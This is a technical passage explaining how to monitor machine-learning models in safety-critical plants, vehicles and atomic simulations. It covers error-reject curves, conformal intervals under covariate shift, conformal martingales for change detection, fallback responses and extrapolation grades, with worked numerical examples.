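An error-reject curve shows the effect of each threshold. To draw it, the engineer takes predictions whose true outputs are known and rejects them one by one, starting with the highest score. The curve plots the share of accepted predictions that are wrong (the "peril" in the LADDR tests) against the share rejected.

In the plant example from the first section, 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a monitor that rejects 80 outputs removes 35 of the errors. The table adds two stricter thresholds and compares their losses. Each rejection counts as a loss of 1, because the plant has to use its fallback, and each accepted error counts as a loss of either 10 or 100.

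| Outputs rejected | Errors accepted | Share wrong among accepted | Total cost if an accepted error costs 10 | Total cost if an accepted error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5.0% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 80 | 15 | 1.6% | **230** | 1,580 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.6% | 250 | 700 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.2% | 410 | **500** |

Random rejection would leave the curve flat at 5%, while a perfect score would bring it to zero after 50 rejections. The best threshold depends on the costs. If an accepted error costs 10, the plant should reject 80 outputs, but if it costs 100, the plant should reject 400, even though 351 of those are correct.

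The same reasoning gives a rule for a single input. Accepting an output that has a probability p of being wrong has an expected cost of p times the cost of an accepted error. The monitor should therefore reject the output if

p > (cost of a rejection) / (cost of an accepted error)

With the costs above, the limit is 10% or 1%. Setting the limit from costs is one way to choose γ in Altieri and colleagues' rule. F1 ignores these costs, which is one reason not to use it to set a safety threshold.

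A stricter threshold can reject many inputs that should be accepted. In one of Schultz and colleagues' tests, which sorted materials by chemical similarity, the threshold with the best F1 accepted 80% of the similar materials, but only 64% of what it accepted was similar. Raising that share to 95% meant lowering the threshold until it accepted only 20% of the similar materials.

An error-reject curve describes only the conditions in the test data. If engineers have no examples of errors, they can still set the false alarm rate, for instance by placing the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on a calibration set of ordinary inputs, but they won't know how many errors the monitor will miss.

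Engineers should also remove examples the model is known to get wrong from the data that define what is normal. When Guérin and colleagues did this with a simple monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at 68%.

### When bad inputs are rare

A monitor can catch nearly all bad inputs and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of inputs lead to bad outputs, and the monitor flags 95% of those and 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are bad and 9,900 are good. The monitor flags 95 bad inputs and 495 good ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are real.

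In general,

share of alarms that are real = b × c / ( b × c + (1 − b) × f )

where b is the share of inputs that are bad, c is the share of bad inputs that the monitor catches, and f is the share of good inputs that it flags. The same monitor gives very different results as b changes:

| Share of inputs that are bad | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
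| 0.1% | 2% |

This monitor would look excellent on a benchmark in which half the inputs are bad. If 1% of inputs are bad, engineers would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 1%, without missing more errors, for half of its alarms to be real.

Altieri and colleagues' results show on real data that most of a detector's alarms can be false. At one error limit, about 0.9% of the predictions in their naval data set were bad. The best detector caught 90% of these while flagging only 12% of the good predictions, among the lowest rates in the study. Even so, only about 6% of its alarms would be real. In their power data set, 6.4% of predictions were bad, but the detector flagged 67% of the good ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real.

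Such a monitor can still be useful. In the example with 10,000 inputs, only five of the 9,410 accepted outputs are bad, so the error rate among accepted outputs falls from 1% to about 0.05%. If the fallback is easy to run, 495 unnecessary uses may be acceptable in exchange for avoiding 95 bad outputs. But if an operator has to check every alarm, they may soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

### Conformal intervals

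Instead of accepting or rejecting an output, a monitor can put an interval around it. Conformal prediction sets the width of this interval from the model's past errors. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Freeze the model.
2. Compute its absolute error on each example in a calibration set that was not part of the training data.
3. Sort the errors and select one according to the coverage required. With 99 errors, the 90th smallest gives 90% coverage.
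4. Add this error to each new output and subtract it from the output to get the two ends of the interval.

If the 90th smallest error is 1.8 °C, an output of 77 °C becomes an interval from 75.2 to 78.8 °C.

To see why the method works, suppose the new example comes from the same process as the 99 calibration examples, and the order of the 100 examples carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors, so there is a 90% chance that its rank is 90 or lower. In that case, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. This result does not depend on the model or the shape of the error distribution.

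For n calibration errors and a coverage of 1 − α, the required rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With nine errors and 95% coverage, the rank is 10, but there is no tenth error, so the interval is infinite.

The 90% is an average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. The standard deviation of the actual coverage across these sets is about 3 percentage points with 99 examples per set and about 1 point with 999.

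Coverage is also an average over inputs. Suppose 90% of plant readings are steady and have errors below 1 °C, while the other 10% come just after a valve changeover and have errors of 16 to 24 °C. An interval of ±1 °C contains the true value only for the steady readings, which gives 90% coverage overall. If a new schedule makes half of all readings changeovers, coverage drops to 50%. An interval of this kind also has the same width everywhere, so it would be ±1 °C even at a flow of 75, where the plant has no training data.

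Engineers can use a distance score to vary the width of a prediction interval. They divide each calibration error by a scale that grows with the input's distance from the training data, take the 90th smallest ratio, and multiply it by the new input's scale. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.5 °C, an input with a scale of 1 gets an interval of ±1.5 °C and a remote input with a scale of 4 gets ±6 °C. The average guarantee still holds if the engineers fixed the scale before they looked at the calibration errors. But the width is reliable at remote inputs only if the assumed relation between distance and error holds there, and few calibration examples are remote enough to test that.

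### Weighting the calibration errors

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repaired the guarantee for covariate shift. When the mix of inputs changes, a calibration error from an input that has become more common should count for more. Its weight is the density ratio:

w(x) = (density of x among the new inputs) / (density of x among the calibration inputs)

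The new input also gets a weight. Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The half-width of the interval is the smallest calibration error for which errors up to that size carry at least 90% of the total weight.

In the plant with the new schedule, changeovers rise from 10% to 50% of readings, so each has a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. Steady readings fall from 90% to 50% and have a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56. Suppose the calibration set has 90 steady readings and nine changeovers, with changeover errors of 16, 17, 18 and so on up to 24 °C. If the new reading is a changeover, the weights are:

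| Readings | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, errors below 1 °C | 90 | 0.56 | 50 |
| Changeover, errors of 16 to 24 °C | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| New reading, error treated as infinite | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The weights total 100, so the interval must cover errors with a combined weight of 90. The steady readings contribute 50 and the eight smallest changeover errors contribute 40, so the half-width is 23 °C. This restores the average coverage, but the interval is nearly useless. A new steady reading also gets ±23 °C, because the weights correct for the mix of inputs and do not adjust the interval for each one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, explains the weighting with a similar example of two groups whose frequencies change.

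Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear model to a quarter of the data, used another quarter for calibration, and tested on the remaining half. To create a shift, they drew test examples with probabilities that depended on two of the five variables. The table shows the average coverage over 5,000 random splits. The target was 90%.

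| Test data | Method | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Ordinary conformal | 90.2% |
| Covariate shift | Ordinary conformal | 82.2% |
| Covariate shift | Weighted conformal, true density ratio known | 90.8% |

With weighting, coverage varied more from one split to the next. Unequal weights make the calibration set behave like a smaller one, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also points out. A common estimate of its effective size is

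(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 99 calibration readings in the plant example, this gives about 36.

### Why the interval becomes infinite

Weighted intervals widen as the new input moves into regions where calibration data are rare, because its own weight rises. Suppose each of the 99 calibration examples has a weight of 1. If the new input's weight exceeds 11, the calibration errors together carry less than 90% of the total weight, so a 90% interval is infinite.

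Where there are no training or calibration data, such as at a flow of 75 in the plant, the density in the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Tibshirani and colleagues' proof excludes this case by requiring that new inputs occur only where calibration inputs could also occur. Reweighting errors measured at flows of 40 to 60 cannot reveal the error at 75. An infinite interval is therefore the correct output, and a monitor can treat it as an alarm.

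The warning depends on an accurate density ratio, which *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes as the method's key assumption. Engineers have to estimate this ratio. They can train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from recent inputs and use the odds it gives that an input is recent as the weight. If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being recent, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Only relative weights matter, so the two sets can differ in size.

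This requires many recent inputs, though not their true outputs, so it suits a lasting change in production better than a single strange reading. Conformal tests that run over time can help detect such a change. In a region with no data, the classifier itself is extrapolating, and its estimate could be too low to produce an infinite interval, so a separate distance check is still useful. Weighting also doesn't correct for concept shift, because the old errors don't describe the new relation between inputs and outputs.

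Recent theory deals with the coverage guarantee for the particular calibration set an engineer has, rather than an average over all possible sets. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the uncertainty in coverage depends on a measure of how unequal the density ratios are across all inputs, and that this dependence is unavoidable. Bounds based only on the largest ratio can be far too pessimistic. In one of the paper's examples, the ratio is about 21 in a small region and 0.99 elsewhere. Such a bound divides the size of the calibration set by about 21, whereas the formula for effective size reduces it by less than a quarter.

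Pournaderi aims for higher coverage than the engineer needs, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability for a single calibration set. He also studies clipping, which caps very large ratios, and compares weighting with rejection sampling, which randomly discards calibration examples until the rest resemble the new inputs. Which method gives the narrower valid interval depends on the shift.

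## Detecting change across a stream of inputs

A monitor that checks each input separately can miss a change that shows only across several inputs. Suppose the cooling plant takes one reading per second, each reading gets a distance score, and successive readings are independent. In ordinary operation, a score in the highest 0.1% occurs about every 17 minutes, so a single one is weak evidence of a change. Ten scores in a row in the highest 20% occur less than once every four months, so such a run is much stronger evidence, even though none of the ten scores would be alarming by itself.

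Testing each reading separately also produces false alarms at a steady rate. The 36 an hour from a 99% limit add up to 864 a day. To get only one a year, engineers would need a limit that one in 31.5 million ordinary readings exceeds, and a calibration set of about that size to find it. A sequential test instead accumulates evidence across readings and can cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

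### Betting against the calibration set

A conformal martingale is a sequential test in the form of a gamble. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that new inputs are stranger than those in the calibration set. Each new input goes through four steps:

1. Compute its score, such as the distance to the nearest training example.
2. Turn the score into a p-value, p = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (n + 1), where n is the size of the calibration set. If four of 99 calibration scores are at least as high, p is 0.05.
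3. Multiply the capital by the payoff of the bet, for example 0.5 × p^(−0.5).
4. Raise an alarm if the capital has reached a limit, such as 100.

| p-value | Payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the capital from 1 to 125 and trigger the alarm. Eleven p-values of 0.1 raise it from 1 to 154, which also triggers the alarm. A single p-value of 0.001 raises it only to 15.8, and the ordinary readings that follow soon reduce it. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) therefore recommends martingales for detecting changes in a process, alongside separate tests for individual outliers.

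If the new inputs come from the same process as the calibration set, all p-values are about equally likely and the average payoff is 1, so the expected next value of the capital equals its current value. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that the probability of the capital ever reaching c times its starting value is then at most 1/c, a result known as Ville's inequality. With a limit of 100 times the starting value, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. If more than 1% of gamblers starting with 1 could reach 100 and stop there, the average capital across all gamblers would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game.

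The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Readings from a plant usually violate this assumption because each one resembles the one before. Suppose the flow spends 10% of its time near the edge of its usual range, in stretches of several minutes. Each stretch is ordinary, but it gives a p-value of about 0.1 every second, so a gambler who starts with 1 reaches the limit in 11 seconds.

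Taking one reading an hour would make the readings less dependent on each other but would delay the alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) avoids assuming independent readings by testing a model's predictions of how the system moves from one state to the next. This requires a model that gives probabilities for the next observation, which a plain temperature formula does not.

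### Emergency braking in heavy rain

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested martingales on a simulated car. The car drove at 90 to 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle about 100 metres ahead. A neural network used camera images to estimate the distance 20 times a second, and a controller used the estimate to brake.

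The network learned from 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20, on a scale that goes up to 100. Its average error on test images was 0.56 metres. Another 2,040 images formed the calibration set. The rain gradually increased during the test drives, and Cai and Koutsoukos counted images as out-of-distribution once the setting passed 20. The rain changed the images but not the car's physical behaviour. In one drive, the distance error grew to almost 11 metres and the car hit the vehicle.

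They built two detectors:

- The *autoencoder detector* produces several slightly different reproductions of each image. The reconstruction error of each reproduction gives a p-value, and the p-values together give a capital for that image. The detector then keeps a running total, S = max(0, previous S + log(capital) − δ), where the allowance δ stops S from rising on ordinary images. With δ = 6 and a log capital of 20 for every image, S rises by 14 per image and passes a limit of 156 after 12 images.
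- The *window detector* uses a network that learned to map all training images close to a single point. An image's distance from that point gives one p-value, and the detector computes the capital from the latest 5, 10 or 20 images only.

Both detectors average the capital over many bets of the form ε × p^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1. The bet in the table above has ε = 0.5. Without the window, the correlation between consecutive images would make the capital grow even in light rain.

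| Detector | False alarms in 108 drives with light rain | Missed in 92 drives with heavy rain | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 to 1.0 seconds |
| Window | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.6 to 1.0 seconds |

The ranges cover different settings of each detector. A car at 100 km/h travels 17 to 29 metres in 0.6 to 1.04 seconds, so even these short delays use up much of the braking distance.

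The low number of false alarms was measured in tests and does not follow from Ville's inequality. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for alarm limits that kept the average delay below 25 images. Zero false alarms in 108 drives is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3% per drive. One drive they describe took seven seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 drives total only about 13 minutes.

The autoencoder's p-values are not truly independent either, since they all come from the same image. When the car passed a speed limit sign that the autoencoder reproduced badly, the detector's total rose although nothing was wrong. With 20 reproductions, this detector also took about 75 milliseconds per image, longer than the 50 milliseconds between images. The window detector took about 2 milliseconds.

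In a separate test, the team used lines painted on the road to mislead a network that steers a car. The detectors flagged all 105 attacks as unusual, but only 69 made the car crash.

In *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022) repeated the braking test with an autoencoder that also uses the predicted distance. One version of the score gives more weight to the pixels that contribute most to the prediction.

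| Change | Missed out of 50, plain score | Missed out of 50, weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Rain setting of 30 to 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Distances of 15 to 45 metres left out of training | 11 to 13 | 2 to 3 |
| Vehicle ahead twice the usual size | 0 | 0 |

The weighted score detected more of the missing distances but raised 3 or 4 false alarms in 50 ordinary drives, while the plain score raised none. The missing distances were probably hard to detect because an image of a car 30 metres away looks much like images from 14 and 46 metres.

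### Harmless and harmful changes

An ordinary martingale can raise an alarm after any lasting change in the scores, even one that makes prediction easier. Prinster and colleagues developed a weighted version to avoid such alarms. It requires true values because its score is the model's absolute error. When the mix of inputs changes, it weights each calibration error by the density ratio, as in weighted conformal prediction, so a correctly estimated covariate shift no longer lowers the p-values.

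A second martingale runs alongside the first and uses only the inputs, with scores based on their nearest neighbours. It determines when the weighting starts, and together the two martingales help identify the cause of a change.

| Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale on errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which the weights correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe to correct |
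| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis in the middle row is uncertain because a concept shift may also be present, as with the flow meter that reads 10% low.

In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 examples without reducing the coverage of the model's intervals. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. They then measured how many examples each method needed to detect a harmful concept shift, using for comparison a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that directly tracks how often the model's intervals miss the true value.

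| Data | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Tracking missed intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weighting made little difference to the speed of detection, so its benefit is fewer unnecessary alarms. A weaker guarantee shortened the delays to between 102 and 156 examples. Under that guarantee, the average time to a false alarm is at least a set number of readings, which Prinster and colleagues chose to be 20,000. At one reading per second, this could mean a false alarm every five and a half hours on average.

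The paper's proof needs the assumption that a new observation may depend on which values have occurred so far, but not on their order. The first four versions of the paper omitted this assumption. Plant readings violate it too when each depends mostly on the one before.

### Late changes and reused calibration sets

The classic form of the method computes a p-value for each new score, then adds the score to the calibration set. Scores added after a change therefore make later ones look normal. Suppose a fault pushes every new score above all 99 calibration scores. The first faulty reading gets a p-value of 0.01, but after 99 faulty readings have been added, the next one gets about 0.25 on average.

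Keeping the calibration set fixed prevents this but makes the p-values depend on each other. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derive the exact dependence. The calibration scores divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, and the chance that the t-th new score falls into a particular gap is

(1 + number of earlier new scores in that gap) / (n + t)

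With 99 calibration scores, the first new score has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding them all. If it does, the highest calibration score was probably rather low, so the chance that the next new score also exceeds them all nearly doubles, to 2 in 101. A test that ignores this dependence could accumulate false evidence of change from ordinary data.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes an earlier solution by Shaer and colleagues, which adds a fee to every bet to account for uncertainty in the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration scores and 95% confidence, under one version of the fee, the gambler profits only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than 0.043. The limit on false alarms then holds only for the 95% of calibration sets that are representative enough.

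Kuang and Xia replace the fee with payoffs based on their formula. Their method reached an 80% detection rate sooner in all of Shaer and colleagues' artificial tests, and its false alarm guarantee holds on average over all calibration sets. They also prove that a calibration set of fixed size caps the detection power of every method that makes no assumption about the distribution, so waiting for more readings is no substitute for more calibration data.

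A long quiet period also delays detection. With the bet 0.5 × p^(−0.5), each ordinary reading typically reduces the capital by about 18%, because most payoffs are below 1. After 4,000 such readings, the capital is around 10⁻³³⁶, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero unless the software stores the logarithm. If a fault then gives every reading a p-value of 0.01, the capital takes about 480 readings to reach the limit, compared with three if the fault had been there from the start.

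Shaer and colleagues' method bets less when there is no evidence of a change, which reduces this loss but does not eliminate it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the method's median detection delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 ordinary inputs. Liu and colleagues instead divide the starting capital among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so the one who starts just after the change still has their full share.

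If that gambler's share is 1/4,000 and each reading multiplies it by 5, making up the difference takes only about five extra readings. The actual shares are somewhat smaller. After 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary inputs, the method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier martingales. Liu and colleagues prove that any method that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit must have some delay of this kind, which grows with the logarithm of the quiet period. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) also restarts the betting and reports the same logarithmic growth.

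### Batches, timescales and consistency

A simpler approach compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference, across all values, between the share of training data below a value and the share of recent inputs below it. Suppose training flows spread evenly from 40 to 60, but today's all lie between 49 and 51. At a flow of 49, 45% of the training data lie below and none of today's readings do, so the statistic is 0.45. A distance score would not flag any of today's readings, because they are all close to the centre of the training data. The temperature estimates are probably as good as ever, so an alarm based on the statistic would only show the operator that the plant is running differently.

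*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies this statistic to a sliding window. To set the alarm limit, it runs the monitor on 50 streams without any change, records the highest value in each, and takes the 97th percentile of those maxima. With only 50 streams, the two highest maxima largely determine the limit. The limit also applies only to streams of similar length. The paper also tests a martingale that needs no separate limit for each model. At one setting, the martingale detected every change for one family of classifiers but only 57–77% of changes for another.

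When Prinster and colleagues ran Podkopaev and Ramdas's change detector in batches of 50 examples instead of one at a time, the average detection delay rose from 111–193 examples to 197–289. But checking after every example took much more computing time.

Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, propose combining three monitors. The first checks the current input and output, the second detects patterns such as oscillation in the recent past, and the third extends the current trend into the near future. If the plant's estimated temperature is 84 °C and rising by 0.5 °C a minute, the third monitor could warn two minutes before the temperature passes a limit of 85 °C. They argue that persistent errors matter more than a single wrong output, which a well-designed system can survive.

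They report results only for the present-time monitor, which looked for dark, overexposed or blurred images of welds at a Renault plant. It caught 90–100% of the bad images, depending on the defect, but 21–32% of its alarms were false.

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, check a model's outputs against each other instead of against training data. Their tool, Clemont, stores every past input and output. It raises an alarm if

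distance between two inputs ≤ ε and distance between their outputs > δ

In the plant, ε could be 0.1 litres per second at equal pressure, and δ could be 2 °C. If the model gave 77 °C at a flow of 50 litres per second and now gives 84 °C at 50.05, at least one output is probably wrong, although the check can't determine which. Gupta and colleagues built Clemont for classifiers and say it extends easily to regression. Clemont found inconsistent outputs even from image classifiers trained to resist small disturbances, though fewer than from ordinary ones.

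The search for close inputs has to finish before the next input arrives, and it slows down as the record grows. Clemont took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision for large image models, which is too slow for a car's camera.

Consistent outputs can also be inaccurate. The output of the plant's linear formula changes by only 0.05 °C when the flow changes by 0.1, so it would never trigger the alarm, even at a flow of 75, where it may be 9.5 °C off. When an input is unlike any earlier one, there are no close neighbours to compare its output with. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, stronger image corruption usually led to fewer alarms, probably because the corrupted images were no longer close to the originals.

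### Concept shift and late measurements

Combining many readings does not help an input monitor detect a pure concept shift, such as scale building up in the heat exchanger. The consistency check misses it too, because the frozen model still gives the same output for the same input. The oversized vehicle in the braking test was easier to detect because it changed the images as well as their relation to distance.

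To detect the scale, engineers could occasionally reattach the thermometer and run a martingale on the differences between measured and estimated temperature. Suppose only 2% of the differences in the calibration set were 1.5 °C or more. A new difference of 1.5 °C then has a p-value of about 0.02 and a payoff of 3.5. Four such measurements in a row raise the capital to 156 and trigger an alarm, even though each error is within the permitted 2 °C.

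Keeping the sign of the difference helps, because scale always makes the water hotter than estimated. Measurements taken days apart are less correlated than readings taken every second, but longer gaps delay detection. In Prinster and colleagues' tests, the weighted martingale needed 116 to 190 true values on average to detect a concept shift. Collecting that many would take five to eight days with hourly measurements, or four to six months with daily ones.

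## What the system does with a flagged prediction, and what regulators ask for

A flag is useful only if the system's next action is safer than using the flagged prediction. Suppose the cooling plant must keep its outlet water below 85 °C, and the monitor has rejected a prediction of 77 °C. Engineers can choose from five common responses.

| Response | In the cooling plant | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
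| Widen the margin | Allow for an error of 6 °C instead of 2 °C, and so assume the water could be at 83 °C | A margin that is valid for the unfamiliar input |
| Hold the last value | Keep using the last accepted temperature | A known limit on how fast the true value can change |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Run all the pumps at full speed | A rule that works for the same input |
| Stop | Shut the plant down | A safe state, and time to reach it |
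| Hand over to a person | Alert the operator | Time, and information that does not come from the model |

Widening the error margin keeps the plant running, but the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues showed that error margins are least reliable for unfamiliar inputs. A wider margin is therefore best for inputs only slightly outside the training data.

Holding the last accepted output works for a limited time. If that output was 77 °C and was right to within 2 °C, the water was at most 79 °C. If the water can warm by no more than 0.5 °C a minute, it needs at least 12 minutes to reach 85 °C. That is long enough to get past a few bad readings but not a lasting fault.

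A simpler controller used as a fallback must not also be unreliable outside the training data. A straight line fitted to the same training record would be no more trustworthy than a neural network at a flow of 75. Running the pumps at full speed wastes electricity but doesn't require a temperature estimate. Adelard doubts that a conventional system could take over an AI component's whole function, and expects that control will usually pass to a person. However, a fallback can do less than the model as long as it keeps the plant safe.

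Stopping also has drawbacks. An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, and unnecessary reactor shutdowns put extra demand on the reactor's protection systems. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, gives the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then has more unnecessary trips, each of which can shut down the reactor.

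### Handing over and returning to the model

A handover works only if the person has time to act. Suppose the monitor takes two minutes to confirm a problem, the operator takes five to diagnose it, and the pumps take three to cool the water. Those ten minutes fit within the twelve available. If the water could warm by 1 °C a minute, only six minutes would be available, and the response would have to be automatic.

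Long periods without trouble make handover harder. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that people may stop monitoring a system that usually works well, and so stop being an effective backup. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it misbehaves, but they have little to check in a neural network. An alarm should therefore come with the raw readings, the variable that caused it and, if possible, a measurement from a separate instrument.

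The joint paper also asks developers to consider when and how control can return to the AI. If the system switches back as soon as the distance score falls below the alarm limit, it will alternate between the model and the fallback when the score hovers around that limit. Engineers can prevent this by setting a lower limit for returning to the model. For example, the system might switch to the fallback at a score of 10 and return to the model only after the score has stayed below 8 for ten minutes.

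The fallback can also keep the plant in a state that is new to the model. If full pump speed raises the flow to 75, above the highest training flow of 60, the score stays high even after the original fault is gone. The return procedure would first have to slow the pumps while an operator watches a separate thermometer. Hodge and colleagues recommend settling such matters in an update strategy before deployment. The strategy sets out the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the cause.

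### When everything depends on one sensor

A single fault can make the model, the monitor and the fallback all fail if they use the same readings. Suppose one transmitter sends both flow and pressure, and its readings stick at 50 litres per second and 6 bar. If a pump then fails and the true flow drops to 30 litres per second, all three still receive the old readings.

- The model still gives 77 °C, because its inputs have not changed.
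- The monitor accepts this output, because the frozen readings are in the middle of the training data.
- A backup formula, 92 − 0.3 × flow, also gives 77 °C and appears to confirm the model.
- An automatic rule that starts a spare pump when the flow drops below 40 does nothing.

Detecting the fault may not be enough either. If the flow reading sticks at 80 instead, the monitor flags it, but the backup formula uses the same reading and gives 68 °C however hot the water is.

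Shared faults can account for most of the total risk. Suppose the model is dangerously wrong on one day in 1,000, the monitor misses one in 100 of these errors, and a separate protection system fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, they coincide on one day in 10 million. But if the model, monitor and protection system all rely on the same transmitter, and it fails in a way that defeats all three on one day in 10,000, the risk is about a thousand times higher.

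The standard remedy is a layer of protection that uses different equipment. In the plant, this could be a separately wired temperature switch on the outlet pipe that cuts the heat at 85 °C. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports on an exercise in which regulators, operators and technologists suggested checking AI outputs against rules or physics models. Such a check protects against a bad sensor only if it uses measurements from other sensors. Engineers can also detect a frozen transmitter directly, since real readings always fluctuate a little.

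Training data can also be a common cause of failure for a model and its monitor. Adelard points out that any monitor for out-of-distribution inputs depends on the training data, so it has many of the same weaknesses as the model. For example, if the training data includes readings from a faulty sensor, the model learns from them and the monitor treats them as normal. An AI system installed at several reactors could fail at all of them for the same reason.

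### Simulations that can check their own model

In simulations of atoms, the response to a flag can work unusually well. Each step computes the forces on the atoms and moves the atoms slightly. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, gives accurate forces but takes so much computation that simulations using it are typically limited to hundreds of atoms and hundreds of picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A machine-learned interatomic potential is a regression model that predicts the energies and forces DFT would give, with far less computation.

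When the atoms move into an unfamiliar arrangement, the simulation can pause until DFT has computed the correct forces, and the result becomes a new training example. The cooling plant has neither advantage, because the water keeps warming while engineers look for the true temperature.

*Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials* (Podryabinkin and Shapeev, 2016) introduced the extrapolation grade, a score for deciding when to pause. For example, the formula 92 − 0.3 × flow has two coefficients, so its outputs at two flows, such as 40 and 60, determine its output at every other flow. Any output is a weighted combination of those two, and the grade is the largest weight, ignoring its sign.

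| New flow | Weight on the output at 40 | Weight on the output at 60 | Extrapolation grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 100 | −2 | 3 | 3 |

At a flow of 75, the formula gives −0.75 × 80 + 1.75 × 74 = 69.5 °C. A grade above 1 means the model is extrapolating.

For a linear model with m coefficients, the calculation is

c = b(x) A⁻¹

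grade = the largest |cₖ|

where b(x) lists the m quantities that the model multiplies by its coefficients. For the flow formula, these are 1 and the flow. Each row of the matrix A is the same list for one of m selected training inputs. The method selects inputs that make the determinant of A as large as possible, which favours extreme ones. For flows of 40 and 60, the determinant is 20. Replacing 60 with 75 raises it to 35, and the ratio of 35 to 20 is the grade, 1.75.

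The potential in Podryabinkin and Shapeev's main tests multiplies each of 100 quantities describing the arrangement of the atoms by a coefficient. Computing the grade takes little extra work and requires no DFT result. *Accelerating high-throughput searches for new alloys with active learning of interatomic potentials* (2018) extends the method to nonlinear models. For these models, the entries of b(x) are the derivatives of the predicted energy with respect to each coefficient.

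Selecting extreme inputs can make a simulation more reliable even when it raises the average error. Podryabinkin and Shapeev illustrate this with a single particle whose true energy at position x is x² + x³e^(−x²/2). They fit this energy using only an x² and an x³ term. The best fit on typical positions is 0.93x² + 0.21x³, with an average error of 0.25. But this fit has a false peak near x = −3 and falls without limit beyond it, so the particle can escape. A fit to the two extreme positions, −4 and 4, has a larger error of 0.46 but no false peak between them.

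The grade has some of the weaknesses of other distance measures:

- It assumes that the model has the right form. If the true temperature at a flow of 75 is 60 °C, the formula is off by 9.5 °C at a grade of only 1.75.
- It can miss gaps. A flow of 50 has a grade of 0.5 even if the plant has only ever run at 40 and 60.
- It is sensitive to outliers. If the training data include a faulty reading of 500, the method selects 40 and 500, and the grade at 75 drops to 0.92.

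To reduce the last problem, the software described in *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) discards atoms with unusually large forces before selecting training inputs.

### Recording, stopping and retraining

Podryabinkin and Shapeev ran DFT and retrained the potential as soon as the grade passed a single threshold. Later software uses two. *The MLIP package* (2020) sets them at about 2 for recording an arrangement and about 10 for stopping the simulation. Between the two, predictions may be noticeably worse, but the simulation can continue. The loop has five steps:

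1. Run the simulation and compute the grade at every step.
2. Record arrangements with a grade above 2, and stop if the grade passes 10.
3. Choose the most informative of the recorded arrangements and run DFT on them.
4. Retrain the potential with the new results.
5. Restart the simulation, and repeat until a run records nothing.

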